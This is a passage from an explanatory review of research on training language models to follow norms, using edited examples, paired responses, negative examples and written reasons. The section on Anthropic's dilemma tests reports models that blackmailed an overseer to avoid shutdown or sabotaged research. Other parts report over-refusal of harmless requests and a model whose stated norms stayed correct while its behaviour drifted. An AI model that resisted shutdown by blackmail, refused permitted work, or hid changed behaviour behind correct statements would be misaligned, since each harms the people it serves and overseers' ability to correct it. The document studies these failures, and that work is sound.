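| No edits | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to adjectives and plot | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits to adjectives only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Complete edits lower accuracy somewhat on familiar reviews and raise it elsewhere. Partial edits also help when the correlation between genre and label reverses. But when genre merely stops predicting the label, they make the classifier less accurate than no edits would, because it loses a good feature along with the bad one. If the editors had changed only the remarks about the plot, the stronger of the two robust features, the classifier would have scored 79%.

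Joshi and He prove a general version of this result for squared error. They calculate that partial edits are worse than none if the squared means of the edited features add up to less than 0.767, where the total for all robust features is 1. Their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, and including it lowers the threshold to 0.5. The adjectives, at 0.36, are below both thresholds.

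To look for the same effect in real data, they sorted the edited SNLI items by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single kind. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary items, training on insertions, in which workers only added words, raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy on single-word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negation changes from 69.3% to 55.0%, though the negation test had only 80 items. Training on single-word replacements similarly lowered accuracy on insertions. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases reduced accuracy less, probably because those edits cover a wider range of changes.

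Two further results suggest that it helps to vary the edits and mix them with ordinary items. With the number of items fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits covered more kinds of change. When edits of one kind made up a tenth of a training set of 7,000, average accuracy on edited items was about 73%, compared with 71% with no edits. The ordinary items apparently kept the model from neglecting everything that the edits left unchanged.

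The same reasoning applies to the consent rule. An assistant trained only on pairs of situations that differ in the record's consent field may learn to ignore an email in which Mr. Ruiz withdraws his consent.

Joshi and He also explain why edited data hurt on negation. A worker who needs a contradiction can just add "not." Contradictions were already the largest group among items with a negation in the hypothesis, and the edits made that group larger. On the test with "and false is not true," accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary items and 49.6% after training on edited ones. The edits themselves had a spurious feature, much like an apology that appears in every acceptable reply.

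Better pretraining may also reduce the benefit. With the full edited set, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 60.2%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary data, while RoBERTa's was 70.0%, compared with 73.8%. Even the 2024 experiments by Qiu and colleagues used only BERT, RoBERTa and other models of about that size, so we can't tell from them how much today's far larger models would gain or lose.

### Looser edits and automatic edits

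If narrow edits are the problem, one response is to make larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) took a sentence from a film review, picked out the things it mentions, such as "film" and "talents," and had a language model fine-tuned on text of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that also mentions them. In one version, the model also kept the neutral opening of the original. In one example, a sentence about a video game ends with the writer eager to buy it for the PS2, and in the new sentence the writer can't recommend it.

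They compared these looser edits with others, using training sets that each had 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edited. On Amazon reviews, a classifier trained without edits scored 90.4%. Two earlier methods that make minimal edits automatically scored 90.0% and 91.0%, and the looser edits scored 91.9%. But minimal edits written by people also scored 91.9%, and on tweets they beat the looser edits, 80.3% to 78.7%. The automatic minimal edits may therefore have done worse because they were poor edits, not because they were small.

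The similarity between an original and its edit still mattered. When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement that the edit mention the same things as the original, accuracy fell on every test set except the original film reviews. They conclude that the best edits lie somewhere between a minimal change and an unrelated sentence with the opposite label.

In a sample they checked by hand, only about half of the texts in the version with the neutral opening had changed sentiment. Classifiers improved anyway, but such mislabeling would matter more to a developer teaching a norm this way, who would be labeling acceptable actions as violations or violations as acceptable.

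Another response is to have machines produce many more edits. The first attempts came in 2020, when Kaushik and colleagues used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite text in a different tone, to reverse the sentiment of reviews. BERT trained on the systems' output scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, below the 80.0% it reached with the same number of unedited reviews and the 83.3% it reached with edits written by people.

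Two years later Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, obtained much better edits in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier on the original data and measured which words most affected its output.
2. They blanked out those words and trained a second model, T5, to fill the gaps to suit a given label. A penalty discouraged it from restoring the original words when the label was wrong.
3. They asked T5 to fill the gaps for a different label.
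4. They kept an edit only if the first classifier agreed that the label had changed.

They added these edits to 20,000 SNLI items and tested the trained models on six unfamiliar or deliberately difficult datasets. Average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 68.4% for BERT and from 75.1% to 78.3% for a large version of RoBERTa. With human edits, the averages were 65.4% and 78.1%, but there were fewer human edits because they covered only part of the data.

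These numbers don't contradict the result of Huang and colleagues, because Wen and colleagues never compared their edits with an equal number of new SNLI items. Other ways of adding text, such as swapping in synonyms, helped BERT little, so the gain doesn't come from quantity alone. The equal-size comparison also matters less when a machine-made edit costs almost nothing. The weak point is the first classifier, which chooses the words to change and checks the results. It was trained on the original data and may have picked up the same spurious features that the edits are meant to remove.

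More edits do not always help. *CREST* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with film reviews, machine-made edits amounting to 4% of the data improved accuracy on other kinds of text. That accuracy began to fall when the share of edits reached 85%, but recovered when they covered the entire training set. Different edits of the same item seem more useful. When Qiu and colleagues raised the number of edits per SNLI item from one to four, T5's average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 items, but training on 20,000 unedited items gave only 61.2%.

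Standard methods normally shuffle the training data, so the classifier has no information about which two texts belong together. Qiu and colleagues kept each original and its edited copies in the same batch, the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment. They also added a contrastive loss, which pushes the model's internal representations of texts apart when their labels differ and pulls them together when their labels match. An original and its edited copy differ only in the edited words, but the other texts in the batch differ in other ways too, so the model has to use more than the edited words to separate all the differently labeled texts.

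For BERT on inference, average accuracy on unfamiliar data was 52.7% with shuffled data and the standard loss, 53.5% with pairs kept together, and 55.6% with the contrastive loss as well. For T5, keeping pairs together lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 62.8%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 65.0%. Seeing the two halves of a pair together does not reliably help a model unless the loss compares them.

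### Sexism and hate speech

In the experiments closest to teaching norms, classifiers decided whether a post was sexist or hateful. Posting is an action, so a sexist post and its harmless revision resemble an action pair more than a situation pair. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) examined how classifiers trained on such edits treat harmless posts that mention women, Muslims or other groups. A classifier that flags these posts may silence the people it should protect, for example when they report abuse.

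They trained BERT on original posts alone or on a mixture of original and edited posts. They tested it on tweets that contain words for gender or identity and on HateCheck, a collection of test cases that includes many harmless uses of such words. In each cell of the table, the first number is for training on original posts alone and the second is for training on the mixture. The F1 score measures overall performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts harmful and harmless posts equally.

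| Task and test posts | F1 score | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57, 0.65 | 16%, 37% | 64%, 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49, 0.53 | 32%, 49% | 57%, 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60, 0.65 | 36%, 43% | 44%, 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67, 0.88 | 24%, 8% | 35%, 13% |

The overall score rose in all four cases, and the classifier missed far fewer harmful posts. In three of the cases it also flagged more harmless posts, which the overall score alone doesn't show. When the task was detecting sexist tweets, the rate of harmless posts flagged more than doubled.

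Sen and colleagues traced the problem to the kind of edit. An editor can often make a sexist post harmless by changing the gendered word. Because that word is then the difference between the two posts, the classifier learns to treat mentions of women as a sign of sexism. Other edits leave such words in place and make a more general change, such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on edits to gender or identity words flagged harmless posts most often. For hate speech, training on an equal mixture of both kinds of edit reduced these errors without lowering the F1 score.

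The kind of edit may also explain the only case in which false alarms fell. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed words that express emotion. An editor can turn hatred into affection without changing the name of the group, so the name appears in both hateful and harmless posts. After training on these edits, BERT no longer flagged "I absolutely adore Muslims."

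## Direct comparisons of training on pairs and on demonstrations

An experimenter could test whether action pairs teach a norm better than demonstrations by training two copies of a model on the same situations and the same amount of text, changing only whether each acceptable action comes with an unacceptable one. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have run many looser comparisons, but most change several things at once.

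If DPO on action pairs beats SFT on demonstrations, the advantage could come from including unacceptable actions in the training data, from pairing each one with an acceptable action for the same request, or from the different loss. The pairs also usually contain more text, which could contribute to the difference.

The choice of loss matters even when the data are identical. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with three responses and a single pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. In the consent example, the first could be keeping the file and explaining why, the second sending it, and the third asking Dana to rephrase her request. If a model gives these responses probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, its DPO loss is zero, because keeping the file is infinitely more likely than sending it. Its SFT loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and would reach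 zero only if the first response had a probability of 1. An assistant can therefore have a DPO loss of zero and still, most of the time, give a response that nobody demonstrated. A test that only checks whether the model ranks keeping above sending would not detect this.

### Ungrammatical sentences as negatives

In an early controlled test on grammar, *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Noji and Takamura (2020) trained LSTM language models, an older design than transformers, on 80 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They made ungrammatical copies of the sentences by changing the number of a present-tense verb ("is" to "are") or swapping pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves." All the models were trained on the same grammatical text and differed only in an extra loss added to the usual one.

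The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the first kind of sentence, a long phrase separates the verb from its subject, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and are twenty three years old." In the second, a clause separates them, as in "The author that the guards like laughs." Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

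| Extra loss | Long phrase | Intervening clause | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 84.5 | 49.5 |
| Predict whether the next verb is singular or plural | 83.9 | 86.3 | 49.6 |
| Lower the probability of the wrong word | 90.0 | 88.7 | 50.3 |
| Compare the right and wrong sentences | 94.5 | 93.5 | 56.4 |
| Compare the right and wrong words | 99.0 | 93.7 | 50.4 |

The model in the second row learned which words to watch but never saw a wrong one, and it barely improved. The last three models all had wrong words to learn from, yet their scores on long phrases ranged from 90.0 to 99.0. How the loss used the negatives mattered about as much as having them. The best loss, for a right word $w$ and a wrong word $w^*$ after the same preceding words $h$, was

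$$\max\big(0,\; 10-[\log p(w\mid h)-\log p(w^*\mid h)]\big)$$

It falls to zero only when the right word is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one.

To see whether the models had only memorized words, Noji and Takamura removed the negatives for every verb in the test. Accuracy on long phrases was then 90.8%, so about half of the gain carried over to verbs without negatives. When they instead removed the negatives for long phrases, accuracy on them was 90.1%. Most of the remaining errors involved the verb "like," which is far more often a preposition in Wikipedia.

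These results are good evidence that matched negatives can teach a rule that extends beyond the examples. But a program can make a verb ungrammatical by changing one word, and few norm violations are that simple. The test, like the training, was also a choice between two given sentences, whereas an assistant has to produce an action itself.

### Does the unacceptable action need a partner?

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the effect of having negative examples from the effect of matching them to the question. They used the ordinary SFT loss to train two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one on correct answers to school science questions and the other on wrong answers. At test time, they scored each multiple-choice option by its log-probability under the first adapter minus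 its log-probability under the second.

The original model got 60% of the questions right, and training on correct answers alone raised this to 66%. Adding the second adapter raised it to 70% when the wrong answers were unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a question about chemical compounds, and to 81% when they were wrong options from the same question. About 11 of the 15 points gained over training on correct answers alone therefore came from making the wrong answers plausible.

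Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew the science and learned from the wrong answers to stop favoring plausible mistakes. The second adapter may instead have learned to recognize how exam writers phrase wrong options, but that can't fully explain the gain, because wrong options borrowed from other science questions helped less. The method only scores answers that someone supplies, so we can't tell from these results whether the model would write better ones.

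In this experiment, a matched negative was a plausible answer to its own question. Whether it also needs an acceptable partner is a separate matter, and *KTO* (2024) suggests that it may not. The paper introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of acceptable or unacceptable for each response. With equal weights for both labels, the loss for a single response is

$$1-\sigma(u_\theta(x,y)-z)\ \text{ if acceptable}, \qquad 1-\sigma(z-u_\theta(x,y))\ \text{ if unacceptable}$$

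Here $u_\theta$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO, and $z$ is a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference policy overall. KTO compares each response with this baseline instead of with a paired response.

The researchers trained Mistral on ranked replies from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, and had GPT-4 compare the model's replies with those they would have used for SFT. The model won 60.0% of these comparisons after DPO and 65.2% after KTO on the same data. When they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data, the model still won 63.1% after KTO. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so losing the pairs did no detectable harm. Similarly, when Hamdan and Yuret left out the adapter trained on correct answers and compared the original model with the one trained on wrong answers, accuracy was about as good as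 with both adapters.

A negative example may therefore need to fit its situation more than it needs a matching positive example for the same situation. But ordinary chat replies differ in many ways at once, so splitting up their pairs loses less than splitting up minimal pairs would. DPO also requires paired replies, so researchers can't test the effect of pairing under DPO simply by unpairing the data.

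A close match can matter when the pair consists of two situations. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) describes safety data for models that read images. Each pair has a preferred image and a carefully constructed rejected one. When the researchers replaced the rejected image with a random crop of the preferred one and kept the loss the same, the model was worse at balancing safety against needless refusals.

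### Planted features

If pairs help a model find the feature that matters, training on them should make the model less likely to rely on spurious features. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues tested this with SFT, DPO and KTO in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on data where the pattern was not imposed. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine datasets, three sizes of Llama model, three methods and two proportions.

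The researchers planted two kinds of pattern. In some datasets, the preferred responses contained something irrelevant that the rejected ones lacked, such as a date. Other datasets covered only a narrow range of cases. In one mathematics dataset, for example, they added instructions such as "divide it by 20.0" to the problems so that every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. In the "no answer" dataset, the preferred response to a question about a document was always that the document didn't contain the answer.

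The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in percent, with the pattern in 10% and then in 90% of the data.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, common words such as "the" | 55.1, 56.7 | 77.5, 78.1 | 80.2, 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8, 64.3 | 78.7, 77.9 | 80.0, 75.1 |
| Documents, particular words | 46.6, 46.9 | 30.5, 30.7 | 31.1, 30.6 |
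| Documents, dates | 39.9, 42.3 | 31.1, 30.2 | 30.4, 31.7 |
| Documents, answers late in the text | 43.9, 32.0 | 30.5, 30.1 | 30.2, 29.0 |
| Documents, "no answer" | 46.5, 10.8 | 30.9, 28.4 | 30.7, 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5, 32.9 | 40.1, 37.1 | 38.4, 39.9 |

In the two remaining datasets, which also concerned instructions, SFT scored zero, KTO less than 1%, and DPO between 4% and 13%.

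DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, and SFT did better on most of the document questions. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that comparing right with wrong solutions improves numerical reasoning, while learning to reproduce a whole answer helps a model use the document. The training settings could also explain the results. DPO made one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT made three passes with a rate of 0.00002, so SFT probably changed the models much more. The Llama models had already learned to follow instructions and may have been good at school mathematics from the start. If so, DPO could have done better in mathematics because it changed them little, and worse on documents for the same reason. We can't tell without the models' scores from before this training.

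The same doubt applies to DPO's apparent robustness. Its accuracy changed by at most about three points between 10% and 90% in each of the nine datasets. DPO may have resisted the patterns, or it may have learned little at all. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of harm from the irrelevant words and dates, since a model can add a needless date to every answer and still be right.

SFT's drop from 46.5% to 10.8% on the "no answer" data is the result most relevant to norms. If nine in ten demonstrations show an assistant withholding a file, SFT may likewise teach the model to withhold every file. DPO lost only 2.5 points on the same data, but pairs that all favor withholding the file contain the same bias, which might have appeared with longer DPO training.

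### Using the model's own responses as negatives

Writing an unacceptable action for every situation takes time, and the model may be able to supply one. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced a method called DITTO that starts from fewer than ten demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
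2. Have the model write several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Treat every demonstration as better than every response from the model, and responses from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier ones.
4. Train on the resulting pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

DITTO was tested on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, with seven training texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won an average of 77.1% of its comparisons with the other methods, 11.7 points more than SFT on the same texts. In a separate study, 16 people wrote example emails and then compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%.

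Both methods used the same human writing, so DITTO's advantage required no extra demonstrations, though training took 15 minutes instead of two. In the log-linear model described earlier, DPO starts out in the same direction as SFT when its negatives are sampled at random from the model, so any advantage has to come from later steps. Consistent with this, when Shaikh and colleagues sampled all the negatives at the start instead of refreshing them, DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

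The DITTO researchers also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels. One of them wrote four demonstrations and separately labeled 500 pairs of responses from the original model. Training with DPO on the 500 pairs worked less well than training with DITTO on the four demonstrations. This was one person's data, but the result probably applies more widely because the pairs contain only what the original model already does. If an assistant always sends the file, both responses in every pair will send it, and choosing between them can't show the assistant how to withhold it.

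Step 3 is the weak point for teaching norms. A model's email almost never sounds exactly like a particular author, so it is safe to label it worse than the author's own. But an assistant may already keep Mr. Ruiz's file in 30% of its responses, and DITTO would label those as losers too. A developer would have to check which responses break the rule.

Checking a model's solutions is useful in mathematics, where it is easy to do. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reports that adding a model's own wrong solutions to the training data, chosen to emphasize the critical steps, improved performance as much as using eight times as many correct solutions. Training only on correct solutions written by a model strengthened spurious correlations, and adding the wrong solutions helped undo them.

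However, a response that fails a check isn't necessarily a good negative example. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), DPO did worse than SFT on the same set of prompts. The rejected responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and had failed the evaluation, but the researchers suspect that many were partly right. If a rejected reply sends a file but mentions that consent is missing, and the accepted reply withholds the file without mentioning consent, DPO discourages both sending the file and mentioning consent.

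*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses affects the results much more than the quality of the rejected ones. Rejected responses matter too, since Cai and colleagues changed a model's programming score by more than four points by changing only where those responses came from. But a developer who has time to review only one response in each pair should probably review the preferred one.

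### Examples in the prompt

Developers can also put examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. This involves no training loss, so the loss, one of the three possible explanations, can't account for any difference between pairs and demonstrations.

In an early experiment, *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024) compared prompts that contained two questions, each with a good answer, to prompts that contained one question with a good and a bad answer. Both kinds of prompt include two answers, so their lengths are similar. In one task, the model wrote a sentence containing five given words. In another, it replied to Reddit posts, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 1.

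| Model | Five words, two good answers | Five words, good and bad answer | Reddit, two good answers | Reddit, good and bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 77.2% | 80.1% | 0.540 | 0.634 |
| ChatGPT | 81.0% | 86.6% | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 92.3% | 0.590 | 0.660 |

Adding a bad answer helped more than adding a second good one in every row, so extra text doesn't explain the gain. The five-word task is the better evidence because a program can check the result. On the Reddit task, GPT-4 saw labeled good and bad answers before scoring, which may have favored replies written from similar examples. But when the aim was to make GPT-3's answers concise, two good examples brought them closer to the target than one good and one bad example did.

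Gao and Das used either low-rated human replies or the model's own unprompted replies as the bad Reddit answers, and the two worked about equally well. They suggest that people downvote replies for faults such as rudeness, which these models seldom have. A model's own replies have its actual faults, such as sounding impersonal.

In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared single examples with pairs for conveying group norms. They recruited people from four groups of Americans, defined by political party and religious participation, and asked them how appropriate various AI responses to controversial questions were. For each group, they built prompts that showed either the best-rated response to similar questions or both the best-rated and the worst-rated. Members of the group rated the resulting answers on a five-point scale, along with answers from the same model without examples.

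With GPT-4o, showing only the best response lowered ratings by 0.04 points relative to no examples, while showing the best and the worst raised them by 0.10. The pattern reversed when the prompt described types of response, such as politely refusing, instead of showing full responses. Describing only the best type raised ratings by 0.07, and adding the worst type lowered them by 0.01. This may be because a full response has many features and a contrast helps pick out the relevant one, whereas a description already states it. None of the prompts reliably helped Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

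These effects are tiny on a five-point scale. The prompts with two responses were also longer, and Chen and colleagues did not try two good responses. So unlike Gao and Das's experiment, theirs can't separate the effect of a bad example from that of more text.

### Training on norms

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of training on a norm. Over about a year, seven scholars wrote or approved 2,782 demonstrations of how a model should answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. While looking for questions that models handled badly, they also marked unacceptable answers, which yielded 5,386 action pairs with little extra work.

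The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, all with SFT followed by DPO on a large general dataset. The first version had none of the new data, the second had the demonstrations added to its SFT data, and the third had those demonstrations and also had the pairs added to its DPO data. Three senior scholars then compared the three versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version wrote each one.

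The scholars preferred the model with demonstrations in 51.3% of judgments and the one without in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred the model with both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgments and the model with demonstrations alone in 20.9%, a gap that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.166). In the remaining half, they rated the answers equally good or said that both failed. They agreed with one another on individual questions little more often than by chance.

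The pairs had a fair chance to show an effect, since they made up almost 3% of the DPO data, while the demonstrations made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data. But every question in the pairs had already appeared in the demonstrations, so the pairs mainly added unacceptable answers, and the model may have had little left to learn from them. The experiment therefore suggests that such pairs add little after good demonstrations. It does not show how well they would work in place of demonstrations.

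Situation pairs had a larger effect in a narrower test. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer ordinary questions about the same topics. After training on refusals, the model refused 32.9% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. When they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful training requests, this rate fell to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The counterparts also enlarged the training set, so some of the improvement may come from having more harmless requests rather than from matching them to harmful ones.

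A fairer test of Sencar and colleagues' pairs would train another model on an equal amount of additional demonstrations. It would also need to control for explanations, because the scholars' demonstrations gave the reasoning behind each conclusion, which may be part of why they worked so well.

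## Adding reasons to the examples

A developer who finds that bare demonstrations aren't enough can keep one acceptable action per situation and have the response explain why it is right, instead of adding unacceptable actions. The assistant's reply about Mr. Ruiz's file already does this in a small way by giving the missing consent as the reason for keeping the file. A fuller reply might add that customers trust the company to ask before passing on their details.

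### Declining with and without an explanation

Anthropic turned to explanations after its Claude models and others behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models blackmailed that person. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option and used them for SFT on Claude Sonnet 4.

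The model misbehaved in 22% of test runs before this training and 15% afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. It still misbehaved even though every training transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one to be open about uncertainty and work within society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts also declined every time, but it wrote more about its ethical obligations. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gap.

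The two kinds of transcript differ in degree. Even in the sample that Kutasov and colleagues print from the plain set, the assistant gives a short reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system: doing so would compromise its integrity. In the sample from the better set, the assistant lists several obligations, says the metric used to judge it is unfair, and proposes to object through proper channels. This sample shows a better alternative action as well as a fuller explanation, and either could have helped.

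In a third dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains the importance of an earlier accident that cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests different limits for reversible and irreversible measures. Training on three million tokens of such advice lowered misbehavior to about 1%. Reaching that rate with scenarios resembling the test took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

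To produce this dataset, Claude drafted questions based on sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. It then revised the questions and answered them. Finally, it reread each answer beside the relevant section and rewrote it to fit. The misbehavior rate was 2%, within the margin of error, when the researchers skipped revising the questions, and 19% when they skipped the final rewriting. Rewriting can change an answer's recommendation as well as its reasons, so this result shows that the quality of the demonstrations matters a great deal but doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

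All of these experiments used SFT without rejected responses. They show how little bare demonstrations can achieve, even in the thousands, but they don't test action pairs. Pairing a response that declines to blackmail with one that blackmails might have closed the same gap.

### Stock refusals and specific reasons

A reason does not always help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 refusals of harmful requests and separated the stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the explanation that followed. They trained models on different combinations of these parts, always mixed with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions, then asked them truly harmful questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the models answered, using one of the two test sets for that kind.

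| Training response | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reason that names the request | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Adding a reason after the stock refusal made both models answer fewer harmless questions. Deleting the refusal and keeping the reason made them answer many more, but they also answered a few more harmful requests. Kim and Kim argue that an identical opening in every refusal leads the model to associate it with surface features of the requests, such as alarming verbs. Order probably matters too. A model writes from left to right, so if it has learned to open with a refusal, it has already refused before it gives the reason. When the refusal came at the end instead, Llama answered 60% of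 the harmless questions.

Specific reasons also worked better than generic ones. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is specific to the request, while "this kind of behavior is illegal" would fit almost any refusal. Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions when the examples gave specific reasons, but only 66% when the reasons were generic. By the same logic, a reply to Dana should cite Mr. Ruiz's missing consent and not just "our privacy policy," which the assistant could also cite when he has consented.

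### Teaching the norm before the demonstrations

Reasons can also come before the demonstrations, in separate documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written specification of how a model should behave, like the one behind the situation pairs in *SIGMA*. A language model writes many documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. The researchers train a pretrained model on these documents, as they would on any other text, before fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

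Li and colleagues' clearest experiment used demonstrations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favor American things, and the demonstrations don't show which. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation and trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese data. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the demonstrations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

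The method also worked on tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of runs at first. Training on demonstrations that included written reasoning reduced this to 48%, and training on the documents before the demonstrations reduced it to 5%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54%, 14% and 7%. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate fell to nearly zero with or without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

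Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons are better than more detailed rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split the rules into many subrules. Both additions reduced misbehavior and made the models less likely to twist their own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 twisted its rules this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

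### When demonstrations point the other way

The cheese result suggests that reasons can settle questions that demonstrations leave open. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how firmly they do so. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One group of models was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives a voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and has further rules for ties. Another group was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew, and a control group was trained on unrelated text.

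All the models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the profit rule pick the same crew. The models were tested on cases where the two rules disagree. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had first been given text about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if the text had been about profit.

The researchers next replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the rules conflict and the assistant picks the cheapest crew. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still stated the charter's rules correctly, and it expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the model trained without the conflicting examples. A developer who only asked such a model about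 its norms would miss the change in its behavior.

The full results also show how well a few informative demonstrations work without any documents. The next table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model followed the charter. "Deciding demonstrations" are 164 cases, again out of 8,192, in which the rules disagree and the assistant follows the charter.

| Model | Neither | Documents only | Deciding demonstrations only | Both |
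|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37 | 90 | 77 | 92 |

The 164 demonstrations had about as much effect as tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of documents. They are ordinary demonstrations, but they show situations in which the two candidate rules call for different behavior. To write them, a developer has to know which wrong rule the model might learn, which is easier in an invented world with two rules than in an office.

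Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrating a rule. The charter has seven clauses that can decide between crews. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Many of the documents contained worked examples, which contributed to their effect. In a further test with Gemma 3 12B, documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that described the practice without them raised it only to 37%.

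In another experiment, the models learned an invented version of Python from documents, and the researchers demonstrated four of its rules. Four other rules appeared only in the documents, and the models used them less as the number of demonstrations increased. GLM-4.5-Air's rate of using them fell from 75% before the demonstrations to 50% after training on 1,024 examples. The demonstrations never used these rules, which may have taught the model to ignore them.

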